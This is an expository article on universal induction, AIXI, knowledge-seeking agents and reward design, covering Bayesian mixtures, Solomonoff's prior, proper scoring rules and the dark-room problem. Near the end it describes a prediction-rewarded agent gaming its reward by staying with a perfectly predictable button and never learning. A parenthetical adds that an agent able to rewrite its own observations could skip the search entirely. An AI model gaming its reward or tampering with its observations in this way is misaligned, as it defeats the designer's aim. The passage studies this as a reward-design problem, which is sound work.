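# Rewarding artificial agents for prediction, surprise and learning: universal induction and Bayesian reward design

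## Prediction, agents and rewards: the basic set-up

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions and receives information in return. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which the agent also receives numbers called rewards and learns to act so that their total is as large as possible. The rewards usually encode a task. They may be points in a game, marks from a human supervisor, or a signal from a sensor that detects when a robot has reached its charging station.

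A small body of theory studies what happens when the designer drops the task and instead rewards the agent for predicting well, for observing things it did not expect, or for learning. To define such a reward, the designer needs to know what an ideal learner would predict at each moment and how far its beliefs should move after each observation. Two older theories supply this. Bayesian confirmation theory, from the philosophy of science, treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. Universal induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, applies the same rule to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

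### The cycle of actions and percepts

At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment, which sends back a percept eₜ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the percept consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. An agent that computes its own reward needs only the observation. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze, an opponent in a game or the physical world around a robot.

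The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. Mathematically, the agent is its policy. An environment is likewise a rule that gives a probability to each possible percept for every history and next action.

Most practical algorithms also assume that the current observation contains everything relevant about the past, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys a family of agents that do not rely on these assumptions. Such an agent has to remember the past, and it may enter a trap, a situation it cannot leave and in which its options are permanently reduced.

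The agent compares policies by their value, which is the reward it can expect from now on. Since the exchange may never end, the designer gives each future step k a weight γₖ and chooses weights with a finite sum:

V = E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | history before step t ]

E stands for the average over all chance outcomes, given the policy and the environment. The weights determine the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts reward. A designer can set a hard limit, with equal weight on the next m steps and none afterwards, or let the weights shrink gradually. If each step weighs γ times as much as the one before, every future step keeps some weight, so Aslanides and colleagues use an effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which the remaining weight is at most some small fraction of the total. For a fraction of 5 per cent, the effective horizon is 29 steps when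 γ is 0.9 and five when γ is 0.5.

The horizon alone can change what an agent does. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately and 0.8 at each of the next two steps. An agent with a horizon of one step takes the first action, but an agent that weights three steps equally takes the second, because its rewards total 1.6.

To find the best policy, the agent works backwards from the last step. For every history that could arise just before that step, it finds the action with the highest average reward. This gives a value for each history, which the agent uses to choose actions one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the full calculation is infeasible outside small examples, but it still serves as a definition of ideal behaviour in the theory.

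### Predicting from a mixture

All this would be enough if the agent knew the true environment, μ. Normally it does not. A Bayesian agent starts instead with a class of hypotheses, each a complete candidate environment ν, and gives each one a prior weight w(ν) above zero. To predict the next percept e, it averages over them all:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

This average, ξ, is the mixture. Once the percept arrives, the agent revises every weight by Bayes' rule:

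new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight falls to zero and stays there.

An agent's only action is to flip a coin that shows 1 or 0. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is loaded so that 1 comes up three times in four. The first flip shows 1.

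| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of a 1 | Weight × probability | Weight after seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Loaded | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.6 |

The products in the fourth column sum to 0.625, the probability that the mixture gave to a 1. Dividing each product by 0.625 gives the new weights. For the second flip, the mixture gives a 1 a slightly higher probability, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. If the second flip is a 0, the same rule raises the fair coin's weight to about 0.57, above that of the other coin.

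Aslanides and colleagues separate two sources of the agent's doubt about the first flip. The first is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, which the agent has because its weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. The second is noise, which arises because the hypotheses themselves give the percept a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Further flips reduce the uncertainty but not the noise, so an agent that has become sure the coin is fair still gives heads a probability of one half on each flip. In a class of deterministic hypotheses, each hypothesis gives every percept a probability of 0 or 1, so all doubt is uncertainty. Much of the difference between rewards lies in how they treat these two kinds of doubt.

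### Surprise, entropy and divergence

If the agent gave a percept probability p, the surprise of that percept is −log₂ p bits. A percept the agent was sure of has zero surprise, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. With the loaded coin, a 1 has a surprise of −log₂ 0.75, about 0.415 bits, and a 0 has a surprise of 2 bits. The probabilities of successive percepts multiply, so the surprise of a whole history is the sum of the surprises at each step.

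Entropy is average surprise. For the loaded coin it is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.811 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin with two identical faces has an entropy of 0.

The entropy of the percept measures how unpredictable the next flip is, while the entropy of the weights measures how undecided the agent is between its hypotheses. In the example, the weights start with an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.971 after the first flip. If the second flip shows 0, the entropy rises to 0.985, even though the agent has just received good evidence. A drop in entropy is therefore an awkward measure of what the agent learned from a single observation.

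The Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids the difficulty, because it registers a change of belief in either direction. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

If P is the weights after the first flip and Q is the prior weights, the divergence is 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.029 bits. If the second flip shows 0, it moves the weights by a further 0.086 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

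D(P‖Q) can also be read as the average extra surprise per outcome for an observer who predicts with Q when the outcomes follow P. The order of P and Q matters. An observer who takes the loaded coin for a fair one has an average extra surprise of 0.189 bits per flip, while one who takes a fair coin for the loaded one has 0.208. When the divergence measures learning, P is the belief after the observation and Q is the belief before it.

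### From passive prediction to AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor receives a sequence of symbols and gives probabilities for the next one, but does not act. It uses a mixture over computable hypotheses that gives more weight to those with short descriptions (the universal prior). A user can still base decisions on its predictions, as long as those decisions don't affect the data. Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. If the probability of rain is p, the expected losses are 0.1 + 0.2p and p, so the umbrella is better when p is greater than 1/8. The forecaster can treat each day separately because today's choice does not affect tomorrow's weather. Chess moves can't be treated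 separately in this way, since each one changes the positions that come later.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI puts the two halves together: Solomonoff's mixture for prediction, and backward planning for action. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of these agents, calls AIXI the active generalisation of Solomonoff induction. For a horizon that ends at step m, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · Σ 2^(−length of q)

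Each "max" covers the possible actions at one step, and the Σ that follows it covers the percepts that might come back. The last sum runs over every program q that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions, and it counts a program half as much for each additional bit of length. (The same recipe with some other class of hypotheses and some other prior goes by the name AIξ.)

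The last sum covers the imagined future as well as the past. So when AIXI evaluates an action, it accounts for the programs that the result would rule out and the better predictions it could then make. AIXI therefore values information, but only as a means to later reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no computable procedure can evaluate the sum over programs exactly. AIXI still serves as a theoretical limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. However, Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal, which later authors attribute to too little exploration.

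### Why replace the teacher's reward

In AIXI's formula, rewards arrive as part of the percept, and their source is left unspecified. Orseau's main objection in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) is that some "teacher" has to define the rewards, and thereby the tasks, so AIXI as it stands is not a fully autonomous agent. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), adds that a definition of general intelligence that needs a teacher is arguably incomplete. Orseau's alternative is an agent whose only aim is to explore its world as well as possible, and which computes its reward from its own predictions.

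An agent rewarded in this way is autonomous only in a limited sense. A human still chooses the reward formula, the hypotheses, the prior and the horizon, but nobody has to keep supplying judgements once the agent is running. The surprise of a percept is also defined in any environment that returns percepts, including those the designer never thought of, whereas a reward for winning at chess has no meaning in a kitchen. The drawback is that the designer loses the teacher's reward as a way of getting useful work out of the agent.

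Orseau gives a second argument in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, and it generally cannot do both fully. A knowledge-seeking agent is rewarded for exploring, so this conflict disappears. Aslanides and colleagues make the same point and recommend the approach for environments where rewards are rare. However, the conflict disappears because the agent has no other task for exploration to take time from.

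Orseau places his agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Like Solomonoff's predictor, it receives no outside reward, but it can act and plan as AIXI does. The formal change is small. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines a single planning agent and obtains four different ones by changing only the reward and the horizon. The first takes its reward from the percept, the second gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the third gets 1 for each correct prediction, and the fourth gets more the less probable its history was under its prior.

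Any difference in behaviour between these agents may come partly from their horizons. The reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents of Ring and Orseau count every step equally up to a fixed limit. The goal-seeking agent halves the weight with each step, and the knowledge-seeking agent considers only how much it will know at one distant step. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments. Orseau et al. later defined a successor for environments that contain chance, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*.

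### An agent with three buttons

A small example shows how these rewards differ. An agent has a device with three buttons. Its action at each step is to press one of them, and its percept is a single bit, with no reward attached.

Button A always shows 0. Button B flips a fair coin at every press and shows the result. Button C shows the same bit every time, but the agent does not know which bit; it assigns probability 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. The agent knows everything else about the device from the start, including that B is only a coin.

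The agent therefore has two hypotheses, which differ only about C.

| Button | Probability of a 1 if C's bit is 1 (weight 0.9) | Probability of a 1 if C's bit is 0 (weight 0.1) | Source of the agent's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | None |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Noise |
| C | 1 | 0 | Uncertainty |

Pressing A or B never changes the weights, because both hypotheses give the same probability to whatever appears. A single press of C shows which hypothesis is true, and from then on C is as predictable as A. A person who wanted to understand the device would press C once and then stop using it.

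A designer with no task in mind can choose among several rewards. An accuracy reward is high when the agent predicts the next bit correctly or gives it high probability. A surprise reward is high when the mixture gave the bit low probability. An information-gain reward increases with the divergence between the agent's weights after the press and before it. A progress reward, meant for non-ideal predictors, increases as the predictor improves on data it has already seen. These rewards can be compared by which button each would make the agent press and whether the agent would keep pressing it.

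## Choosing the hypotheses and the prior

The agent with three buttons started with two hypotheses about button C, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. In a real design, the designer has to choose both the hypotheses and their starting weights, because Bayes' rule only updates existing weights. For a small device, the designer can list the possibilities by hand. An agent exploring an unfamiliar world needs a class of hypotheses broad enough to include that world. If the class is infinite, the designer cannot give every hypothesis the same positive weight, because the sum of the weights would be infinite.

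*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) argues for Solomonoff's universal prior over all computable hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the idea to two old maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, while William of Occam advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps all the theories that agree with the observations but gives the complicated ones little weight.

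### Simplicity as program length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine if its program begins with a description of that machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of one million 1s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since no program does much better than to list the flips one by one. A hypothesis also has a complexity, K(ν), the length of the shortest code from which the machine can reconstruct it. The universal prior is then

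w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

A 10-bit hypothesis gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one gets about one in a million. The weights cannot sum to more than one, because no program the machine accepts is the beginning of another. If coin flips determine each bit, the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024, the same as its weight. No two programs can come up in the same series of flips, so the chances for all programs sum to at most one.

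### Solomonoff's M and the missing probability

Solomonoff's M uses the coin flips directly. It feeds the universal machine an endless series of random bits as its program, and M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x

A program is minimal if no shorter prefix of it prints x. Each program is deterministic, but M also covers noisy environments. For example, a program that copies the rest of its input to the output behaves like a fair coin. Hutter reports that M equals, to within a constant factor, the mixture ξ that the universal prior gives over a suitable class of hypotheses.

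That class also has to include programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. No general procedure can detect all such programs in advance, so no program can generate a complete list of only the hypotheses that always continue. The mathematician Leonid Levin solved this by admitting the defective hypotheses as well. They are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities of the possible next symbols may sum to less than one.

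Suppose M gives the string 01 a probability of 0.4, and its continuations 010 and 011 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that print 01 and then nothing more. Given 01, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.25, which leaves a quarter unassigned. Solomonoff's normalisation divides the shortfall in proportion:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ M(xb), where the sum covers every possible next symbol b

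In the example, normalisation gives the two symbols probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a reason for this correction: someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The alternative is to read the missing quarter as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds this reading strained because the designer could have represented an ending by a symbol within the sequence. The choice also affects a surprise reward, which for a 0 after 01 would be 1 bit without normalisation and 0.585 bits with it.

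### From dominance to a bound on errors

The main guarantee for a Bayesian predictor follows from one line. The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), none of them negative. Dropping every term except the one for the true environment can only make the sum smaller, so

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

for every history x. This property is dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about surprise:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w(μ)

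An agent that predicts from the mixture can therefore accumulate at most −log₂ w(μ) bits more surprise than someone who knew μ from the start, however long the history. This limit is 1 bit for the fair and the loaded coin at equal weights, and K(μ) bits under the universal prior. Sterkenburg points out that the argument holds even if the data do not come from μ. On every sequence, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a constant.

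To get from surprise to prediction errors, Hutter measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones:

hₜ = Σ ( √ξ(e) − √μ(e) )², summed over the possible percepts e

This distance is never greater than the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the mixture from the truth at the same step, if one measures the divergence in natural logarithms. The expected divergences add up to the expected extra surprise, so

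Σ E[hₜ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The factor ln 2 converts bits into natural units. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected errors over an infinite future sum to at most about 69. If the true probability of a 1 is one half and the mixture gives 0.9, the error is 0.21, so the expected number of steps with an error this large is at most about 330. In a deterministic environment of 100 bits, the true hypothesis has no surprise, so the mixture's total surprise is at most 100 bits. Each percept to which the mixture gave a probability below one half adds more than one bit to that total, so there must be fewer than 100 such percepts.

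Good predictions also lead to good decisions. Hutter proves that if the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the best possible expected loss by at most √(2K(μ) ln 2). In the 100-bit case, if someone who knew μ would expect 10,000 errors, someone using the mixture would expect at most about 12,500, which is 25 per cent more. If someone who knew μ would expect a million errors, the excess would be at most about 2.4 per cent.

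No prior that a short program can compute improves on the universal prior's bound by more than a constant. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter gives the example of an environment that shows the same picture at every step, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, even though anyone who has seen the picture once or twice can predict the rest. A refined bound uses the complexity of the environment given what the agent has already observed, and it falls to a small constant after the first picture.

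Even late in a simple sequence, M's predictions occasionally get worse. After n ones in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below 1/n, but it is higher when n is easy to describe. M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after 2²⁰ ones than after a typical number of similar size. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so the increases must be rare or small.

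### The true environment must be in the class

All these results assume that μ has a weight above zero. Suppose a device strictly alternates between 0 and 1, but the agent considers only the fair coin and the loaded one. The agent will become increasingly certain that the device is a fair coin. Its information gain will fall to zero even though it has not learned the pattern, and it will continue to receive 1 bit of surprise at every step from a completely predictable device.

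The universal class makes this failure less likely. Hutter argues that a physical system outside it would refute the view that computers can simulate all physical processes. He also shows that M does well in some environments outside the class. If no program can compute a coin's probability of heads, M still predicts as well as any computable mixture over coins, apart from a constant that depends on the length of the mixture's program.

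Sterkenburg replies that the assumption is still a restriction, quoting the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, does not share the computational limits of statisticians. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves how much this kind of restriction leaves out. In his simplest setting, a learner guesses each bit of an infinite sequence and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, including some on which another method succeeds. The universal predictor gets its guarantee by concentrating on sequences with a computable source. It is reasonable to assume that the physical world produces such sequences, but the assumption could be wrong. The class is also so broad that it may admit hypotheses that steer the predictor.

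The bounds above also apply only to passive prediction. Hutter (2009) says in his later survey, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, that the known convergence results are much weaker for agents that act.

### Learning that all ravens are black

A prior can give a true hypothesis zero probability even when the hypothesis class contains it. The standard example in confirmation theory is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Hutter models observed ravens as random draws from an infinite population in which an unknown share θ is black. He starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1, which gives probability zero to θ = 1, the case in which all ravens are black.

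This prior works well for predicting the next raven. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next one is black is (n+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. After 100 black ravens it is 101/102. But the probability that the next k ravens are all black is (n+1)/(n+k+1). With n = 100, this is about one half for the next 100 ravens and 1 per cent for the next 10,000, and it tends to 0 as k grows. The hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability 0 after any number of observations, because it corresponds to the single value θ = 1 and a uniform prior gives every single value probability 0.

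Assuming a finite number of ravens helps little. If there are N ravens and the n observed so far are all black, the probability that every raven is black is (n+1)/(N+1). An ornithologist who has seen 100 of a million ravens, all black, should therefore give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.0001. She would have to observe half of all ravens to reach a probability of one half.

One way out is to give up strict generalisations and settle for approximate ones. After 100 black ravens, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.994 to the hypothesis that at least 95 per cent of ravens are black. Hutter prefers to give the strict hypothesis some weight from the start. Suppose half the prior weight goes to "all black" and the other half is uniform over θ. The strict hypothesis gives n black ravens in a row a probability of 1, while the uniform half gives them 1/(n+1). By Bayes' rule, the probability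 of "all black" is then

½ / ( ½ + ½ · 1/(n+1) ) = (n+1)/(n+2)

| Prior | Probability that all ravens are black, after 100 black ones | Probability that the next raven is not black |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, infinite population | 0 | 1/102 |
| Uniform, population of one million | about 0.0001 | 1/102 |
| Half on "all black", half uniform | 101/102 | 1/10,404 |

A single white raven would reduce the strict hypothesis's weight to zero and leave the agent with the uniform half, so the extra weight does no lasting harm if the hypothesis is false. Other values of θ should also have their own weight, such as one half for a fair coin or one sixth for one face of a die. Continuing this way, the designer ends up giving some weight to every computable value, as the universal prior does.

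A prior weight of zero is a serious fault if the designer wants to reward learning. The weight stays zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent cannot earn anything by establishing that hypothesis. With half the prior weight on "all black", observing 100 black ravens gives an information gain of 0.92 bits about whether all ravens are black. Under the uniform prior alone, the agent would still earn something for narrowing down θ, but nothing for discovering that law. The prior also determines how much the agent can earn. When the agent becomes certain of μ, its posterior diverges from the prior by exactly −log₂ w(μ) bits, which is K(μ) under the universal prior.

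Another weakness of uniform priors is that they depend on how the designer describes the problem. If the agent records only "black" or "not black", the first raven has a probability of one half of being black, and the surprise reward for a black raven is 1 bit. If the agent records "black", "white" or "coloured", with a uniform prior over the three proportions, the probability is one third and the reward is 1.58 bits. The universal prior's weights change by at most a constant factor under any regrouping that a short program can carry out.

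The universal class also saves the designer from having to add hypotheses later. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein found general relativity, which explained it, and Bayesians have long disputed what prior a theory should receive when it is proposed after the evidence. In the universal class, every computable theory has its weight from the beginning. A theory merely fitted to the evidence has to contain that evidence, so it is long and its weight is small.

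### Dependence on the reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language. Neth considers an observer who has seen ten 0s. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s. On a machine Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, because the machine's basic operations make the switch easy to express. The name recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Each machine yields a universal prior, and the two priors give different predictions for the eleventh symbol.

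Defenders reply that the disagreement shrinks as data accumulate. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator. If the translator takes 200 bits, the complexity of every environment rises by at most 200 bits, and the bound on total error rises by at most 139. Two universal priors therefore converge to the same predictions with probability 1 when the data come from a computable distribution. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such predictors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

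Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He recommends putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the predictor never starts from a short sequence. In 2009 he still described identifying natural universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

Convergence is less reassuring for rewards than for predictions, because an agent that seeks information collects most of its reward while it is still learning, when the choice of machine matters. Two designers who chose different machines could reward the same discovery differently, and so lead their agents to explore different things first. Agents that work for an external reward have trouble too, because a bad prior can keep them from exploring at all.

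Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. The proof of convergence depends on dominance, which holds for any weights above zero, whether or not they favour short programs. So a designer who wants only eventual success can use any such prior. Favouring short programs speeds up learning in environments with short descriptions but slows it in others.

### When a black raven counts against the rule

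The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that observing an F that is also a G always supports the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs. This criterion leads to a well-known paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple supports the second statement by Nicod's criterion, so it would have to support the first as well.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, prove that universal induction breaks the criterion, and give a simple example. Nearly all the prior weight goes to three sequences:

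- half goes to an endless series of objects that are neither black nor ravens;
- a quarter goes to an endless series of black ravens;
- just under a quarter goes to one black raven followed by an endless series of non-black ravens.

The small remaining probability goes to everything else, so the prior is still universal. All ravens are black in the first two sequences, so the hypothesis starts with a probability of at least 75 per cent. Observing a black raven then rules out the first sequence, which gave the hypothesis most of its probability, and the probability falls to about one half.

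The effect does not depend on this special prior. On any computable sequence without non-black ravens, the probability that M gives to the hypothesis falls infinitely often. The cause is the missing probability in semimeasures. A program that prints the history so far and then stalls never prints a non-black raven, so its weight counts in favour of the hypothesis until the next percept eliminates it. Normalising M removes this support, and the probability then falls only finitely often on any such sequence. Leike and Hutter could not settle the question in general for random sequences.

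In both cases the probability of the hypothesis tends to 1, but more slowly than any computable rate. This is because a short program can print black ravens up to an astronomically distant step that is easy to describe and then print a white one, and no realistic number of observations can rule out such a program.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the criterion is wrong and the theory is sound. They borrow an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. A second contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone draws a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so if both worlds started with a probability of one half, the second now has a probability of 0.91. Seeing a black raven has therefore made it less likely that all ravens are black.

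The example is convincing, and it matters for reward design. If a designer rewarded the agent whenever its confidence in some favoured law increased, the agent would lose out by correctly lowering its confidence after seeing Good's black raven. An information-gain reward would also give reward for this decrease.

### Why no computer can run the ideal predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction, and his argument applies equally to Solomonoff induction. Putnam held that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern and that a program should be able to carry it out. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

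Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, apply the same reasoning to M. Suppose a program could compute M. Then another program could use it to build a sequence z that always does what M considers less likely:

zₜ = 0 if M(1 | z₁…zₜ₋₁) > ½, and zₜ = 1 otherwise

M gives each symbol of z a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. If M were computable, z would be computable too. It would then belong to the class with some fixed positive weight, and by dominance M would give every initial segment of z at least that probability. These two bounds contradict each other once 2^(−t) is smaller than the weight, which happens by step 101 if the weight is 2^(−100). M is therefore not computable.

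A computer can still approximate M by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to its estimate each time one of them finishes printing x. The estimate never falls and tends to M(x), so M is lower semicomputable. At this point, Levin's semimeasures seem to avoid Putnam's dilemma, because M belongs to the class it dominates.

Sterkenburg shows that the escape fails for the predictions themselves. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. If the estimates of the predictions only rose, a program could print 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The predictor would keep making mistakes on the resulting computable sequence, although it is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

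The predictions are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the correct value, but no general method can tell how close the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything beyond it. Normalised M meets this requirement, but the mixture left after removing every program that stalls does not, at least for some universal machines.

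Hutter answers Putnam by treating M as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who makes actual predictions has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence it never learns. An agent we can build will therefore have blind spots that the ideal agent lacks, and a reward it computes from its own predictions will share them.

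Neth connects this difficulty to the dependence on the reference machine by showing that different computable approximations to universal priors do not always converge with one another. A designer who uses one therefore cannot rely on the data to correct an arbitrary choice of machine. This is a problem for defenders of universal priors, who cite convergence to answer the charge of arbitrariness but computable approximations to answer the charge of impracticality.

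## Rewarding accurate prediction

The prediction-seeking agent of Ring and Orseau has the simplest accuracy reward. At each step it guesses the next percept, and it earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its guess is always the percept to which the mixture gives the highest probability:

guess = arg max over e of ξ(e | history and action)

The agent takes the actions that maximise its expected number of correct guesses within its horizon. It does not choose the guesses, because the formula fixes them.

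Rewarding accurate prediction can conflict with learning. Suppose percepts are single bits, every hypothesis is deterministic, and the agent guesses the bit it considers more likely. A wrong guess then rules out hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight, while a right guess rules out at most half, so the agent learns most from wrong guesses, which earn no reward.

### Scoring probabilities

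A reward for correct guesses ignores confidence. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to a 1 makes the same guess as one that assigns 0.99. A designer who cares about the probabilities can use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a score.

Two scoring rules are standard. The logarithmic score is log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the negative of the surprise. The Brier score uses squared error, so if the forecaster reports a probability r for a 1, the loss is (1 − r)² when a 1 appears and r² when a 0 appears.

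A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. It is strictly proper if doing so always worsens her expected score. The table applies four rules to a forecaster who believes that the loaded coin shows 1 with probability 0.75. The last column is the expected distance between the report and the outcome.

| Reported probability of a 1 | Expected correct guesses | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error |
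|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.883 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.811 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.944 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster gets the best expected log score and Brier loss by reporting her true belief, 0.75. Counting correct guesses is proper but not strictly proper, since every report above one half does equally well. The absolute error is improper, even though it looks like a natural measure of accuracy, because she minimizes her expected error by reporting 1 instead of 0.75.

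Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier loss into two parts. If the true probability is p, then

expected loss = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the report is honest and well-informed. The second is the noise in the outcome, which no report can reduce. The log score splits the same way, into a Kullback-Leibler divergence and an entropy.

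The proof that honest prediction is best treats the noise as a constant. Boeken and colleagues trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which stipulates that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. An agent that acts breaks the assumption because it can choose situations with less noise and so lower its loss. Other scoring rules create the same incentive as the Brier score. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scoring rules in general give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme.

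### The dark room

In the three-button example, the agent can press ten times. Button A always shows 0, B flips a fair coin, and C always shows the same bit, which the agent believes to be 1 with probability 0.9.

| Button pressed throughout | Expected correct guesses | Total expected log score (bits) | Total expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −10 | 2.5 |
| C | 9.9 | −0.469 | 0.09 |

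If the agent keeps pressing C, it guesses the first result correctly with probability 0.9 and the other nine with certainty, so it expects 9.9 correct guesses. Pressing A is better under all three rewards. Any plan that includes C lowers the expected number of correct guesses by 0.1, whether the agent tries C at the first step or the last, and a longer horizon does not change this. The agent therefore presses A forever, predicts every result correctly, and never learns what C shows.

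This is a small version of the dark-room problem. A creature that wanted only to predict its sensations could find a dark, silent room and stay there. (An agent that could rewrite its own observations would not even have to look for the room.)

One reply is that exploring now improves later predictions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that a system that minimises its long-term prediction error will take curious actions and so leave the dark room. In the button example, this works if A shows 0 only 95 per cent of the time and the agent has enough presses left. Ten presses of A then earn an expected 9.5 correct guesses, against 9.9 for C, so the agent tries C. With one press left it prefers A, with two it is indifferent, and with three or more it prefers C.

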